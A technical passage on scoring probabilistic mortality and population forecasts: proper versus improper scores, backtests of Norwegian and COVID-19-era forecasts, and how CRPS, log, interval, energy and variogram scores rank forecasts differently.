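$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{VS}=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\mu-Y)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2+v$$

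$$\text{which is lowest when }\mu=m\text{ and }\sigma^2=0$$

The score is not proper, because a forecaster who claims to be certain expects a lower, and therefore better, score than one who states the true variance, v. The expected scores are v and 2v respectively. If life expectancy in a given year has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, they are 2.25 and 4.5.

Keilman notes that the variance-based score doesn't punish forecasts whose variance is too small. For example, the scores of the 2003 forecast for Norway imply that the 2018 population was almost 8% above the forecast mean, or about three of the forecast's standard deviations. If the forecasters had stated no uncertainty, their variance-based score would have improved from 6.57 to about 5.9.

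Their Dawid–Sebastiani score would have been infinite. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{DSS}=\log\sigma^2+\frac{v+(\mu-m)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and this is lowest when μ = m and σ² = v, so the forecaster does best by stating the true variance. Statisticians proposed it as a proper alternative to the variance-based score, and *Estimation and extrapolation of time trends in registry data* (2011) uses it to compare Lee–Carter and age–period–cohort forecasts.

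Keilman also tried a modified interval score, which has a similar fault. The score is α times the width of the interval plus β times the size of any miss, where α is the probability of a miss. With β = 2, this is the ordinary interval score times α. Keilman set β equal to α, so a unit of miss adds the same penalty as a unit of width. Narrowing the interval then always improves the expected score, until the interval is a single point.

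### Deaths inferred from population counts

The error in a forecast of total population combines errors in births, deaths and migration. To separate them, Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, returned to a probabilistic forecast for Norway for 2003–2023, very probably the one described above. They inferred the predicted births, deaths and net migration from changes in the predicted population of selected age groups.

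The people aged 90–94 in 2020 are the people aged 80–84 in 2010, minus those who died and plus net migration. Few people migrate at that age, so deaths account for nearly all the change. If one simulated path has 100,000 people in the group in 2010 and 30,000 ten years later, it implies about 70,000 deaths. A path with 34,000 survivors implies about 66,000, and 3,000 paths give a predictive distribution of deaths. Among people in their twenties, deaths are few and migration accounts for almost all the change.

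The method needs population counts that agree with the registered births, deaths and moves, and official statistics often need "administrative corrections" to make them agree. In Keilman's figures for 2003–2009, these corrections lowered Dutch net migration from 214,000 to 17,000 and raised French net migration from 601,000 to 884,000. They lowered Norwegian net migration only from 188,300 to 187,800, so Norway is one of the easier places to apply the method. Alho and Keilman still report problems with the quality of official population data.

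The evaluation uses the deviance to score each predictive distribution. Twenty years ahead, the distributions for births were more accurate than those for deaths at ages 80 and over, but less accurate than those for deaths below age 75. Net migration was consistently the hardest to predict.

Deaths among the very old were harder to predict than births, even though everyone over 80 in 2023 was already over 60 in 2003. This is because errors in old-age mortality accumulate. If death rates fall faster than forecast, fewer people die at each age and more survive to the next, so both the rates and the number of people exposed to them are wrong.

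The forecast of births may also have been accurate by luck. The 2003 forecast assumed about 1.8 children per woman, while the actual figure fell from 1.98 in 2009 to 1.53 in 2019. Immigration brought more women of childbearing age than expected, and the two errors partly cancelled. The choice of score could matter too, because the Poisson deviance gives the most weight to percentage errors at the ages with the most deaths.

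Beyond 20 years, the birth forecasts appear to lose accuracy much faster than the death forecasts. Hardly any outcomes exist yet to test this, but there is good reason to expect it. A growing share of mothers will have been born after 2003, so errors in forecasting early births carry over to later ones. Deaths are less affected because everyone who dies at 80 or over before 2083 was already alive when the forecast began.

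### Official projections that were always too low

Norway's official projections don't include probabilities, so only their point errors can be scored. In *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections*, Thomas, Syse and colleagues (2022) compared later data with the main alternatives of twelve projections that Statistics Norway made between 1996 and 2018. The projections consistently underestimated life expectancy and generally overestimated deaths.

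A small part of the life expectancy error comes from how the projections define age. They use people's age at the end of the year instead of their age at death, which, together with features of the model, makes projected life expectancy up to half a year lower than in the published statistics. This could account for much of the error one or two years ahead, but not for the larger errors at longer horizons.

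Errors in deaths changed the projected total population by less than half a percentage point over ten years, while errors in migration changed it by more than four points in the worst case. But the total is a poor guide to how much the mortality errors matter, because they are concentrated at old ages. Nine years ahead, the projections tended to underestimate the number of people aged 75–90, who use more health and care services than most.

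Keilman attributes the low forecasts to forecasters' reliance on recent trends. Longevity improved slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s, and few people foresaw the later fall in deaths from heart disease. Statistics Norway has since shortened the period of data it fits, which began in 1950 for the earlier projections, in 1968 for the 2014 projection and in 1990 for those of 2016 and 2018. Thomas and colleagues found somewhat smaller errors in the later projections, but there has also been less time for those errors to build up.

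Revisions can reveal a bias before the outcome is known. If forecasters use all the available information, their next revision should be as likely to go down as up. But Statistics Norway raised its forecasts of life expectancy almost every time between 1990 and 2018. Its forecast for men in 2050 rose from 79 years in the 1993 projection to 87 in the 2018 one. Keilman extended this trend in a straight line and got 97 years, and he thought the true value would probably be closer to 97 than to 87.

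That now looks unlikely. Statistics Norway's 2024 projection lowered the figure to 86.0. Men's life expectancy would have to rise by 0.39 years a year from 2023 even to reach 92, halfway between the two figures. It has risen by an average of 0.24 years a year since 2002.

### One history and few forecasts

The twelve projections all err in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent errors would be, because the projections share most of their outcomes. Only the projections of 1996 and 1999 had a 20-year record when Thomas and colleagues checked them, and those two records have 17 years in common. One unexpected development, such as the fall in heart disease, could make every projection too low. The probabilistic forecast from 2003 provides only one test at 20 years. Its 3,000 paths describe the forecast but don't add outcomes, so nobody can estimate the coverage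 of its 20-year intervals from Norway alone.

Hindsight can also affect a backtest through the choice of score. Alho and Keilman could not change the forecast, which came from a project in which both had been partners, but they chose how to score it after the outcomes were known. The Norwegian table shows that such choices can reverse a ranking. Forecasters could avoid this problem by naming the score and the comparison forecast when they publish.

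By the time a method has a long record, its users have often replaced it. Statistics Norway now uses a variant of the Lee–Carter model that forecasts men and women together, and has already followed its 2024 projections with *Norway's 2026 national population projections* (2026). The errors of the 1996 projection are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the current method is. A backtest can evaluate the current method, but it reintroduces the problem of hindsight.

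Detailed results from the simulations behind the 1996 probabilistic forecast no longer exist, so Keilman had to reconstruct its distributions from published 80% intervals, assuming the distributions were normal. Statistics Norway keeps the figures from its official projections since 1996 in a public database, so anyone can repeat the check. According to Thomas and colleagues, few agencies regularly report how accurate their past projections were. Forecasters who publish every week, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, build up a record much faster.

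## Weekly forecasts and the COVID-19 years

Weekly death counts give a forecaster 52 outcomes a year instead of one, and they have been easier to obtain since the Human Mortality Database began publishing a weekly series in May 2020. The forecaster still has to choose which years to test on. A few extreme outcomes can decide the result of a test that includes 2020 and 2021, but a test that ends in 2019 doesn't show how the model performs when such outcomes occur.

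### A French cohort from 2015 to 2023

*Stochastic Mortality Model with Fractional Lévy Dynamics* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the survival of French men born in 1935. In its model, the risk of death rises steadily with age, and random shocks with lasting effects disturb it. Of the model's three versions, the Poisson version generates these shocks from rare, separate jumps, while the gamma and tempered stable versions use many small ones.

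They fitted each version to the share of men aged 65 in 2000 who were still alive one to 14 years later. They then forecast this share for 2015–2023, when the men were 80 to 88. The table gives errors in percentage points. The first two columns are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

| Version | Typical error, 2001–2014 (fitted) | Typical error, 2015–2023 (forecast) | Largest error, 2015–2023 |
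|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.03 | 1.01 | 2.09 |
| Gamma | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Tempered stable | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The Poisson version has the best fit but the worst forecasts. He and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts to the pandemic. The version was fitted to calm years, so its estimated rate was about one jump in 14,000 years, which left almost no allowance for a shock.

However, the reported errors combine all nine years, five of which came before the pandemic. A rough calculation suggests that the pandemic explains only part of the Poisson version's error. Suppose half the men are alive at 85, and 11% of them die that year instead of 10%. The surviving share is then 44.5% instead of 45%, a difference of half a percentage point. The Poisson version's error of 2.09 points is about four times as large, so it probably had the wrong trend as well. The largest errors of the other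 two versions are below half a point. These versions may have been slightly too pessimistic before 2020, so that the pandemic brought the outcomes closer to their forecasts. Separate errors for 2015–2019 and 2020–2023 would show how the pandemic affected each version's accuracy.

The test also scores only the expected survival curve. The three versions differ mainly in the probabilities they give to shocks, and a squared error of the expected curve doesn't measure those.

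He and colleagues did not test whether the differences were significant, because they considered a Diebold–Mariano test "not well supported" with so few yearly observations. But they had applied the same test to men born in 1885, and one of those comparisons rejected equal accuracy with a p-value of 0.0005 using only ten yearly observations, from 1966 to 1975. Their caution should also apply to that result. The surviving share in a given year depends on deaths in earlier years, so errors carry over from year to year and the ten values are far from independent.

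### One year after the shock

Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, fitted a model to deaths among American men from 1968 to 2023, divided into six causes and 13 age groups, and tested it on 2024 alone. The model includes a jump in 2020 that fades at a different speed for each cause. The jump was largest in the category that contains COVID-19 but faded quickly there, while the smaller rise in deaths from external causes, such as accidents, lasted longer.

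Two forecasts started from the observed rates of 2023. One let the effect of the jump keep fading in 2024, and the other held it at its 2023 level. The RMSE of the log death rates was lower for the fading forecast than for the other, by 2% with equal weight on every cell, by 9% with cells weighted by population, and by 21% (0.048 against 0.060) with cells weighted by deaths.

The 2024 data matter as new evidence because each cause's fading pattern has three parameters, estimated from only three years after 2020. But all 78 cells come from one calendar year, and a mild winter would have lowered many of them together. The comparison is also easy, because mortality was already recovering by 2023 and any model that predicted further recovery would probably have beaten one that predicted none.

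Liu and Zhou also forecast life expectancy at age 35. The observed value for 2024, 43.58 years, fell near the top of the 90% interval of 42.86 to 43.67. Their model gives a new pandemic-like jump a probability of 1.9% a year, so the chance of at least one is 3.7% after two years and 5.5% after three. The interval's lower limit is the 5th percentile, so it hardly reflects new jumps until that chance passes 5% in the third year, 2026, when the limit drops sharply. Before then, an interval score would barely distinguish this model from one that rules out pandemics.

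The estimate of 1.9% is based on a single pandemic in 56 years. Its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 12% a year, or from one jump every 380 years to one every eight years.

### How one extreme year changes each score

Suppose a forecaster issues normal forecasts of the log death rate for ten years, with a standard deviation that is right for ordinary years. In one year the outcome is five standard deviations above the median. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the death rate that year is about 10% higher than expected. A second forecaster has the same medians but twice the standard deviation. The table gives the expected averages over the ten years, and those that have units are in units of the correct standard deviation.

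| Measure | Correct width, ordinary years only | Correct width, one extreme year | Double width, ordinary years only | Double width, one extreme year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Log score | 1.42 | 2.62 | 1.74 | 2.04 |
| Interval score, 95% | 4.68 | 16.76 | 7.84 | 12.16 |
| Coverage, 95% intervals | 95% | 85.5% | over 99.9% | 90% |

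The extreme year accounts for 25 of the 34 units of squared error, but the two forecasters tie on this measure because it ignores the width of the forecast. In the coverage test, the year counts as one miss. On the log score and the interval score, that one year is enough to put the wider forecast ahead, even though its width is wrong for ordinary years. The CRPS penalises distant outcomes less heavily and still slightly favours the narrower forecast.

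Which forecast is better depends on how often such years occur. By the same arithmetic, the wider forecast has the better expected log score if they occur more than once in about 28 years. The threshold is once in 25 years for the interval score and once in seven for the CRPS. Liu and Zhou's range of one jump in eight years to one in 380 includes the thresholds for the log score and the interval score, so the American record isn't enough to show which forecast is better on those two scores.

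A forecast that kept the ordinary width and assigned a small probability to a shock would do better than either. With 2% of the probability on a second normal distribution centred five standard deviations higher, the average log score would have been 1.78.

### Excluding, keeping or separating shock years

*A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* restricts its main test to 2015–2019 to avoid distortions from the pandemic. This is reasonable when every model in the comparison lacks a shock component, because all of them miss 2020 badly and the ranking then depends on which has the widest intervals.

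But a forecaster in 2014 could not have known which years to leave out. If evaluators remove years because mortality was unusual, they remove years that the intervals missed, and the model looks better calibrated than it was. Insurers also hold capital for these years. It isn't obvious when a shock ends, either. When the French weekly model forecast 2020–2024 from data up to 2019, death rates at ages 70–74 were still outside its 95% intervals after 2022.

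Keeping the COVID-19 years in a backtest shows how the forecast performed for its users, but it lets one event dominate the average, as the pandemic may have done in the log scores for England and Wales.

The best solution is to report separate scores for ordinary and extreme years, along with the pooled score, and to decide how to separate the years before computing any scores. The French weekly study presents 2020–2024 separately, but only in graphs without scores, because it treats the forecast as an estimate of what would have happened without COVID-19. It therefore interprets the forecast errors as excess mortality rather than as failures of the model. This is reasonable only if the forecast would have been right without the pandemic. The intervals treat the estimated parameters as exact, which makes them too narrow, particularly in the fifth year, so some of the apparent excess could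 be ordinary forecast error.

Forecasters face the same choice with the data they fit. Liu and Zhou found that removing the jump from their model distorted its estimate of how much each age shares in the long-term decline in mortality. With the jump included, the estimates were almost the same as those from data ending in 2019. A model with an explicit shock term can therefore use the pandemic years without distorting the trend.

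### Forecasts that know the weather

The French weekly model predicts deaths among women aged 50 and over in 12 regions. It extends the Lee–Carter model with a seasonal pattern and with the delayed effects of temperature and influenza. For 2015–2019, the study first used the observed temperatures and influenza rates, then replaced them with simulations from a model fitted to 1990–2014, as a real forecaster would have to do.

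| Measure | No temperature or influenza | Observed values | Simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all ages | 4.21 | 4.02 | 4.12 |
| Log score, all ages | 3.27 | 3.23 | 3.25 |
| Interval score, all ages | 36.07 | 34.24 | 35.72 |
| Coverage, all ages | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| CRPS, ages 90–94 | 8.09 | 7.55 | 7.89 |
| Interval score, ages 90–94 | 75.10 | 68.45 | 74.71 |
| Coverage, ages 90–94 | 94% | 92% | 94% |

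With simulated values, the model loses about half of its improvement in CRPS and four fifths of its improvement in interval score. Versions that simulate only temperature or only influenza have worse interval scores than the model with neither.

A conditional test, which uses observed values, measures how well the model predicts deaths when the weather and the influenza season are known. It leaves out uncertainty about the weather and influenza, just as treating estimated parameters as exact leaves out parameter uncertainty. The uncertainty about weather and influenza is large at old ages. For women aged 90–94, the simulated time series account for 20% of the interval's width when the model uses observed temperature and influenza, and 48% when it simulates them.

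Conditional tests are useful for separating errors in the mortality model from errors in the weather forecast, and they are fairly realistic a few days ahead, when temperature forecasts are good. But an insurer can't use them to judge how accurate a five-year forecast will be.

Even the simulated test is not fully out of sample, because the study chose details such as the number of weeks over which heat and influenza affect mortality by comparing fits to 1990–2019 data, which include the test years.

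The study also concludes that temperature and influenza make the intervals sharper and better calibrated. The interval scores support the claim about sharpness, but the coverage figures don't show better calibration. Overall coverage is 93% in all three columns, and at ages 90–94 it is further from 95% with observed values. The study notes that the full model with simulated values has the highest coverage in several older age groups, but coverage above 95% doesn't mean better calibration. At ages 80–84 the full model's coverage is 96%, against 95% for the model without temperature or influenza.

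The conditional approach is more problematic when one of the known values is closely related to the outcome. Robben, Barigou and Kleinow (2025), in *Granular mortality modeling with temperature and epidemic shocks*, model weekly deaths at ages 65 and over in 21 French regions. Each region is in a baseline, heat or respiratory state, and the chance of switching depends on temperature, influenza and hospital admissions for COVID-19. They fitted the model to data from 2013 to mid-2022 and forecast the next two years using the observed values of all three variables, which they call a hypothetical scenario.

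Robben and colleagues judged the result from graphs. The intervals contained the excess deaths of the 2022–23 winter at ages 90 and over and were narrower in the milder winter of 2023–24. But the model was given the actual influenza levels for each winter and the actual number of COVID-19 hospital admissions until March 2023. Many of the patients who died did so within weeks of admission, so the admissions are nearly an early count of the deaths. Robben and colleagues conclude that the model gives reliable short-term predictions, but their test supports a weaker claim, that it converts known epidemics and temperatures into deaths fairly well.

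### Ten windows and one winter

In *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data*, Miao, Li and Chen (2025) avoid the pandemic by using weekly data for 30 countries from 2015 to 2019. They fit a model with a shared trend and a separate trend for each country, then apply boosting, which repeatedly fits the same kind of model to what remains unexplained. They test it on ten expanding windows, which end one month apart from March to December 2018, and forecast 52 weeks ahead from each.

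The ten windows contain 520 forecast weeks but cover only about 91 distinct weeks, and all ten include January to March 2019. Miao and colleagues argue that repeated sampling makes the results more reliable. It does make them less dependent on a single jump-off date, but a severe or mild winter in early 2019 would still affect every window, and probably many of the 30 countries at once.

A test on these years also can't show how the model would handle a worldwide shock. Winter comes at the opposite time of year in Australia and New Zealand, so Miao and colleagues replaced these countries' death rates with their reciprocals before fitting, which turns winter peaks into troughs. On the log scale, this reverses every movement, including non-seasonal ones. If a pandemic raised death rates everywhere, the transformed rates in these two countries would fall while those elsewhere rose. The shared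 trend would then push the two countries' forecasts in the wrong direction, and the country-specific trend would have to correct for it.

### Forecasting COVID-19 deaths during the pandemic

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths had no earlier years of data to draw on, but they had many targets to forecast. In *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020) forecast cumulative recorded deaths in more than 3,100 American counties up to two weeks ahead by combining several simple linear and exponential extrapolations. Their intervals extended above and below each forecast by the largest relative error of the past five days. Averaged over counties, the two-week intervals contained more than 94% of outcomes.

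If errors are exchangeable, as in the earlier argument for conformal intervals, five past errors should give coverage of only five in six, or 83%. The higher figure is probably due to the choice of target. Many counties had few deaths, so their totals often didn't change. Most of a cumulative total is also already known when the forecast is made. If 100 people have died and the forecast is for 10 more, but 15 die, the forecast is off by a third for new deaths and by only 4% for the total.

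The evaluation of the intervals covers 11 April to 20 June 2020, which gives about 220,000 combinations of county and day but only five separate two-week periods. It also uses death counts downloaded on 21 June, which may include corrections made after the forecast dates.

Larger comparisons needed a score for forecasts issued as a set of quantiles. Johannes Bracher and colleagues proposed the weighted interval score for this purpose in 2021. For a forecast with median m and K central intervals, each with its own probability of a miss αₖ, it is

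$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,S_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\right)$$

where S is the interval score. Multiplying by αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in its penalty, so each unit of a miss counts once and the width counts αₖ/2 times. The result is twice the average quantile loss over the 2K + 1 stated quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS and gets closer to it as the forecaster states more evenly spaced quantiles.

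Suppose a forecast for one week has a median of 100 deaths, a 50% interval of 90 to 112 and a 95% interval of 70 to 150. If 105 people die, the three terms are 2.5, 5.5 and 2, and the score is 10/2.5 = 4 deaths. If 160 people die, the terms are 30, 53.5 and 12, and the score is 38.2. Beyond the widest interval, each additional death adds one to the score, compared with 40 for the 95% interval score alone. A single extreme week therefore has much less influence on a comparison.

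The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts in this format every week, before the outcomes were known. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated its forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. A combination of the submitted models was the most consistently accurate forecast. About two thirds of the 27 individual models beat a naive baseline, but their accuracy varied greatly between places and periods. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. The ranking of the individual models is less certain than the success of the combination, because those 18 months include about 80 weekly forecast dates but only a few waves of infection.

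## Four forecasts scored by every criterion

Comparisons on real data, such as the Forecast Hub's, can't show whether a score ranked the forecasts correctly, because nobody knows the true distribution of the outcome. A constructed example avoids this problem.

Take the log death rate at one age, subtract the correct median and divide by the correct standard deviation. Suppose this standardised error truly has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four forecasters describe it:

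- A states the truth.
- B has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2.
- C has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5.
- D has the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5.

Suppose the correct median death rate is 0.040 and the correct standard deviation of the log death rate is 0.10. A's 95% interval runs from 0.033 to 0.049, B's from 0.027 to 0.059 and C's from 0.036 to 0.044. D's median is 0.042, about 5% too high.

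### The expected scores

Every figure has a closed form. Write φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, μ and σ for the forecast's mean and standard deviation, z for 1.96 and s for √(1 + σ²). Two auxiliary functions shorten the formulas:

$$M(x)=2\varphi(x)+x\,(2\Phi(x)-1)\qquad L(x)=\varphi(x)-x\,(1-\Phi(x))$$

M(x) is the average distance between a standard normal outcome and the point x. L(x) is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds x, counted as zero when it doesn't. The expected values are then

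$$\text{absolute error}=M(\mu)\qquad \text{coverage}=\Phi(\mu+z\sigma)-\Phi(\mu-z\sigma)$$

$$\text{interval score}=2z\sigma+40\,\big[L(z\sigma+\mu)+L(z\sigma-\mu)\big]$$

$$\text{CRPS}=s\,M(\mu/s)-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\qquad \text{log score}=\tfrac12\ln 2\pi+\ln\sigma+\frac{1+\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For B, for example, s is √5, so the CRPS is 2.236 × 0.798 − 2 × 0.564, or 0.656.

| Measure | A: correct | B: too wide | C: too narrow | D: biased |
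|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coverage, 95% intervals | 95% | 99.99% | 67% | 92% |
| Interval score, 95% | 4.68 | 7.84 | 8.88 | 5.29 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.656 | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| Log score | 1.42 | 1.74 | 2.23 | 1.54 |

A, B and C have the same absolute error because they have the same median. Coverage separates B and C from A but is only slightly affected by D's bias. D's 95% interval misses 7.9% of outcomes instead of 5%, and a test would need about 500 independent forecasts to detect that difference with 80% power. A test that counts only the outcomes below the interval needs about 125, because 7.2% of outcomes fall there instead of 2.5%. A test of whether the average standardised error is zero needs only about 32. With one outcome a year, most mortality records don't provide even 32 independent forecasts. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils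 in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) advises against formal calibration tests in most applied work because forecasts are often correlated.

The direction of D's bias doesn't affect any figure in the table. A forecaster whose mean was −0.5 would have the same scores as D, but would expect too few deaths instead of too many. An annuity provider would set aside too much money using that forecast and too little using D's.

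### Why proper scores disagree

The interval score, the CRPS and the log score all rank A first, as proper scores must. Below A, the log score and the 95% interval score give the order D, B, C, while the CRPS gives C, D, B. Proper scores can rank these three differently because propriety guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the truth.

C and B differ only in width, and C, the narrower forecast, scores better on most outcomes under either score. Keilman's plots of the CRPS for these two standard deviations show that the narrower forecast scores better when the outcome is within about 0.9 of the mean, which happens about 63% of the time here. Under the log score, it scores better within 0.86 of the mean, or 61% of the time.

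The scores disagree because they penalize the remaining outcomes differently. C's CRPS is 0.35 better than B's if the outcome is exactly 0 and 0.73 worse if it is 3, so one outcome of 3 cancels C's advantage from about two outcomes of 0. C's log score is 1.39 better than B's at 0 and 15.5 worse at 3, so one outcome of 3 cancels C's advantage from eleven outcomes of 0.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS always prefers a forecast that is too narrow to one that is too wide by the same factor. Their argument is short. The extra CRPS that a forecaster incurs by stating F when the truth is G is

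$$d(F,G)=\int\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2dx$$

The expected excess CRPS from forecasting F when the truth is G stays the same if F and G are swapped, and it doubles if every value doubles. B states a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1, so its excess is the same as for stating 1 when the truth is 2. C states 0.5 when the truth is 1, which is the same error at half the scale, so B's excess is exactly twice C's. In the table, B's CRPS is 0.092 above A's and C's is 0.046 above. The result holds for any distributions that differ only in scale, not just normal ones.

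For normal forecasts with the right mean, the extra log score is

$$\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

Doubling the standard deviation worsens the log score by 0.32, and halving it worsens the score by 0.81. Halving improves the first term by 0.69 but quadruples the squared error measured in the forecast's own standard deviations. Buchweitz and colleagues find that forecasts that are too wide also score better than those that are too narrow in most, though not all, of the scale families they examined. With a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, doubling and halving the scale worsen the log score equally.

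The CRPS favours the narrow forecast when two standard deviations are wrong by the same ratio, as B's and C's are, but the wide one when they are wrong by the same difference. If B had stated 1.5 instead of 2, its standard deviation would be 0.5 too large where C's is 0.5 too small, and B would beat C with an extra CRPS of only 0.028. Bosse and colleagues' description of the CRPS as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence similarly therefore need not contradict the theorem.

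The interval score can agree or disagree with the CRPS ranking, depending on its level. For 50% intervals the expected scores are 2.54 for A, 2.70 for C, 2.86 for D and 3.03 for B, the same order as under the CRPS. Quantiles near the centre of C's distribution are close to the right ones, so its errors there add little to the score. The CRPS averages the quantile loss over all levels, most of which lie well away from the tails, whereas the 95% interval score uses only the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

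The same pattern appears in data from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the top forecasters of deaths by log score and by CRPS. The combined forecast came first on both, but one model was sixth on the log score and second on the CRPS, while another was fourth on the log score and eighth on the CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS. Reporting only one score can therefore favour one type of forecaster, and someone choosing a model by the CRPS should also check its coverage.

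A forecaster who knows which score the evaluators will use may also adjust the forecast to it. Suppose the standard deviation in the years ahead is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and the forecaster must state a single normal distribution centred on 0. The best standard deviation to state is 1.46 for the log score and 1.15 for the CRPS. The incentive to adjust comes from the restriction to a normal forecast, because the mixture of the two distributions would be the best forecast under both scores if the forecaster could state it.

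For death counts, the asymmetry applies to the forecast's level as well as its width. If deaths have a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, a Poisson forecast with a mean of 200 has an expected log score 30.7 worse than the true distribution, but a forecast with a mean of 50 is only 19.3 worse. The Poisson deviance, which is based on the log score, also favours forecasts that are too low over those that are too high by the same factor. The difference is negligible when forecasts are wrong by a factor of 1.1, with a penalty of 0.47 for the high forecast and 0.44 for the low one.

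Bosse and colleagues suggest the log score for problems such as hospital capacity, where caution is better than overconfidence. The same reasoning applies to an insurer's capital. The CRPS suits comparisons of typical errors because a single extreme year influences it less.

Even a proper score ranks A first reliably only over a long record. In records of 20 independent forecasts, A's average log score is better than C's 98% of the time, but better than D's only 87% of the time.

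### Two ages and their sum

Each of these scores judges one quantity at a time, so a forecast can score well at every age and still be wrong about how death rates at different ages move together. Suppose the standardised errors at ages 70 and 75 each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are perfectly correlated, so that a mild year lowers both by the same amount. One forecaster states this, while another states the same distribution at each age but treats the errors as independent. The two forecasters get the same age-by-age scores, coverage and PIT values for every possible outcome.

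Their forecasts of the sum differ. With correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so its standard deviation is 2 under perfect correlation and 1.41 under independence. When the errors are perfectly correlated, the second forecaster's 95% interval, which assumes independence, contains only 83% of outcomes. Coverage falls as the number of ages grows, because the standard deviation of a sum of n errors is n under perfect correlation and √n under independence. With 30 ages, the 95% interval contains 28% of outcomes.

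Life expectancy is close to such a sum, since a small rise in the log death rate at any age lowers life expectancy roughly in proportion. Suppose a 10% rise in every death rate lowers life expectancy by one year, that 20 age groups contribute equally, and that the log rate in each has a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation of life expectancy is then about 1 year if the errors are perfectly correlated and 0.22 years if they are independent.

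Annuity values depend on the same correlations, over time as well as between ages, because the chance of surviving to 90 is the product of the survival probabilities for each year until then. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* gives 80% intervals for the price of an annuity that pays a woman aged 60 one unit a year. The interval is 4.373 to 4.386 for a five-year annuity and 15.044 to 15.603 for a thirty-year one, which is about 43 times as wide. Good coverage for deaths at each age wouldn't show that these price intervals are right.

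Denuit and Frostig show a related effect in *Association and heterogeneity of insured lifetimes in the lee–carter framework*. Under the Lee–Carter model, policyholders' lifetimes are positively dependent because all policyholders face the same uncertain death rates. An insurer that assumes independence systematically underestimates the capital it needs.

Overstating the correlation between ages can also mislead. An insurer that sells life insurance at younger ages and annuities at older ones gains on one product when it loses on the other, so its risk depends on the difference between the errors at the two ages. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 when the errors are independent and 0 when they are perfectly correlated. A Lee–Carter forecast that ignores the leftover variation makes the errors at all ages perfectly correlated, so it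 can overstate how well the two products offset each other.

Meseguer cites a 1997 comparison by William Bell in which a separate random walk with drift for each age gave better short-term forecasts than several models of all ages together. Meseguer warns that separate models are still unlikely to describe the overall uncertainty accurately and can produce an odd age profile. Age-by-age backtests don't penalise either problem.

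### Scores that include correlation

The simplest remedy is to score the derived quantity. The forecaster computes life expectancy or an annuity value from each simulated future, and the evaluator scores the resulting distribution against the observed figure. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, treat this as one case of a general principle, that a proper score remains proper when the same transformation is applied to the forecast and the outcome. Each value must be computed from the death rates of a single simulated future. Computing life expectancy from the 97.5th percentile of the death rate at every age gives an interval limit that assumes errors are perfectly correlated across ages, whatever correlation the model has.

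A good score for a derived quantity doesn't guarantee good forecasts of its parts. For example, the errors at two ages might be perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 1, while a forecaster treats them as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.41. The forecaster then gets the correct standard deviation for their sum, 2, but the interval at each age is 41% too wide. Evaluators therefore need the age-by-age scores as well.

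The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. If **y** is the list of outcomes at all ages, and **X** and **X′** are independent draws from the joint forecast, it is

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert$$

where the bars denote the ordinary straight-line distance. For a single age this is the CRPS.

The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, compares the gaps between pairs of ages:

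$$\text{VS}_p=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

The evaluator chooses the weights w and the power p, which is often 0.5. The table gives the expected scores of the two forecasts when the true errors are perfectly correlated.

| Measure | Perfectly correlated forecast | Independent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each age | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval for the sum | 95% | 83% |
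| Interval score for the sum, 95% | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| CRPS for the sum | 1.128 | 1.157 |
| Log score for the sum | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Energy score | 0.798 | 0.857 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 |

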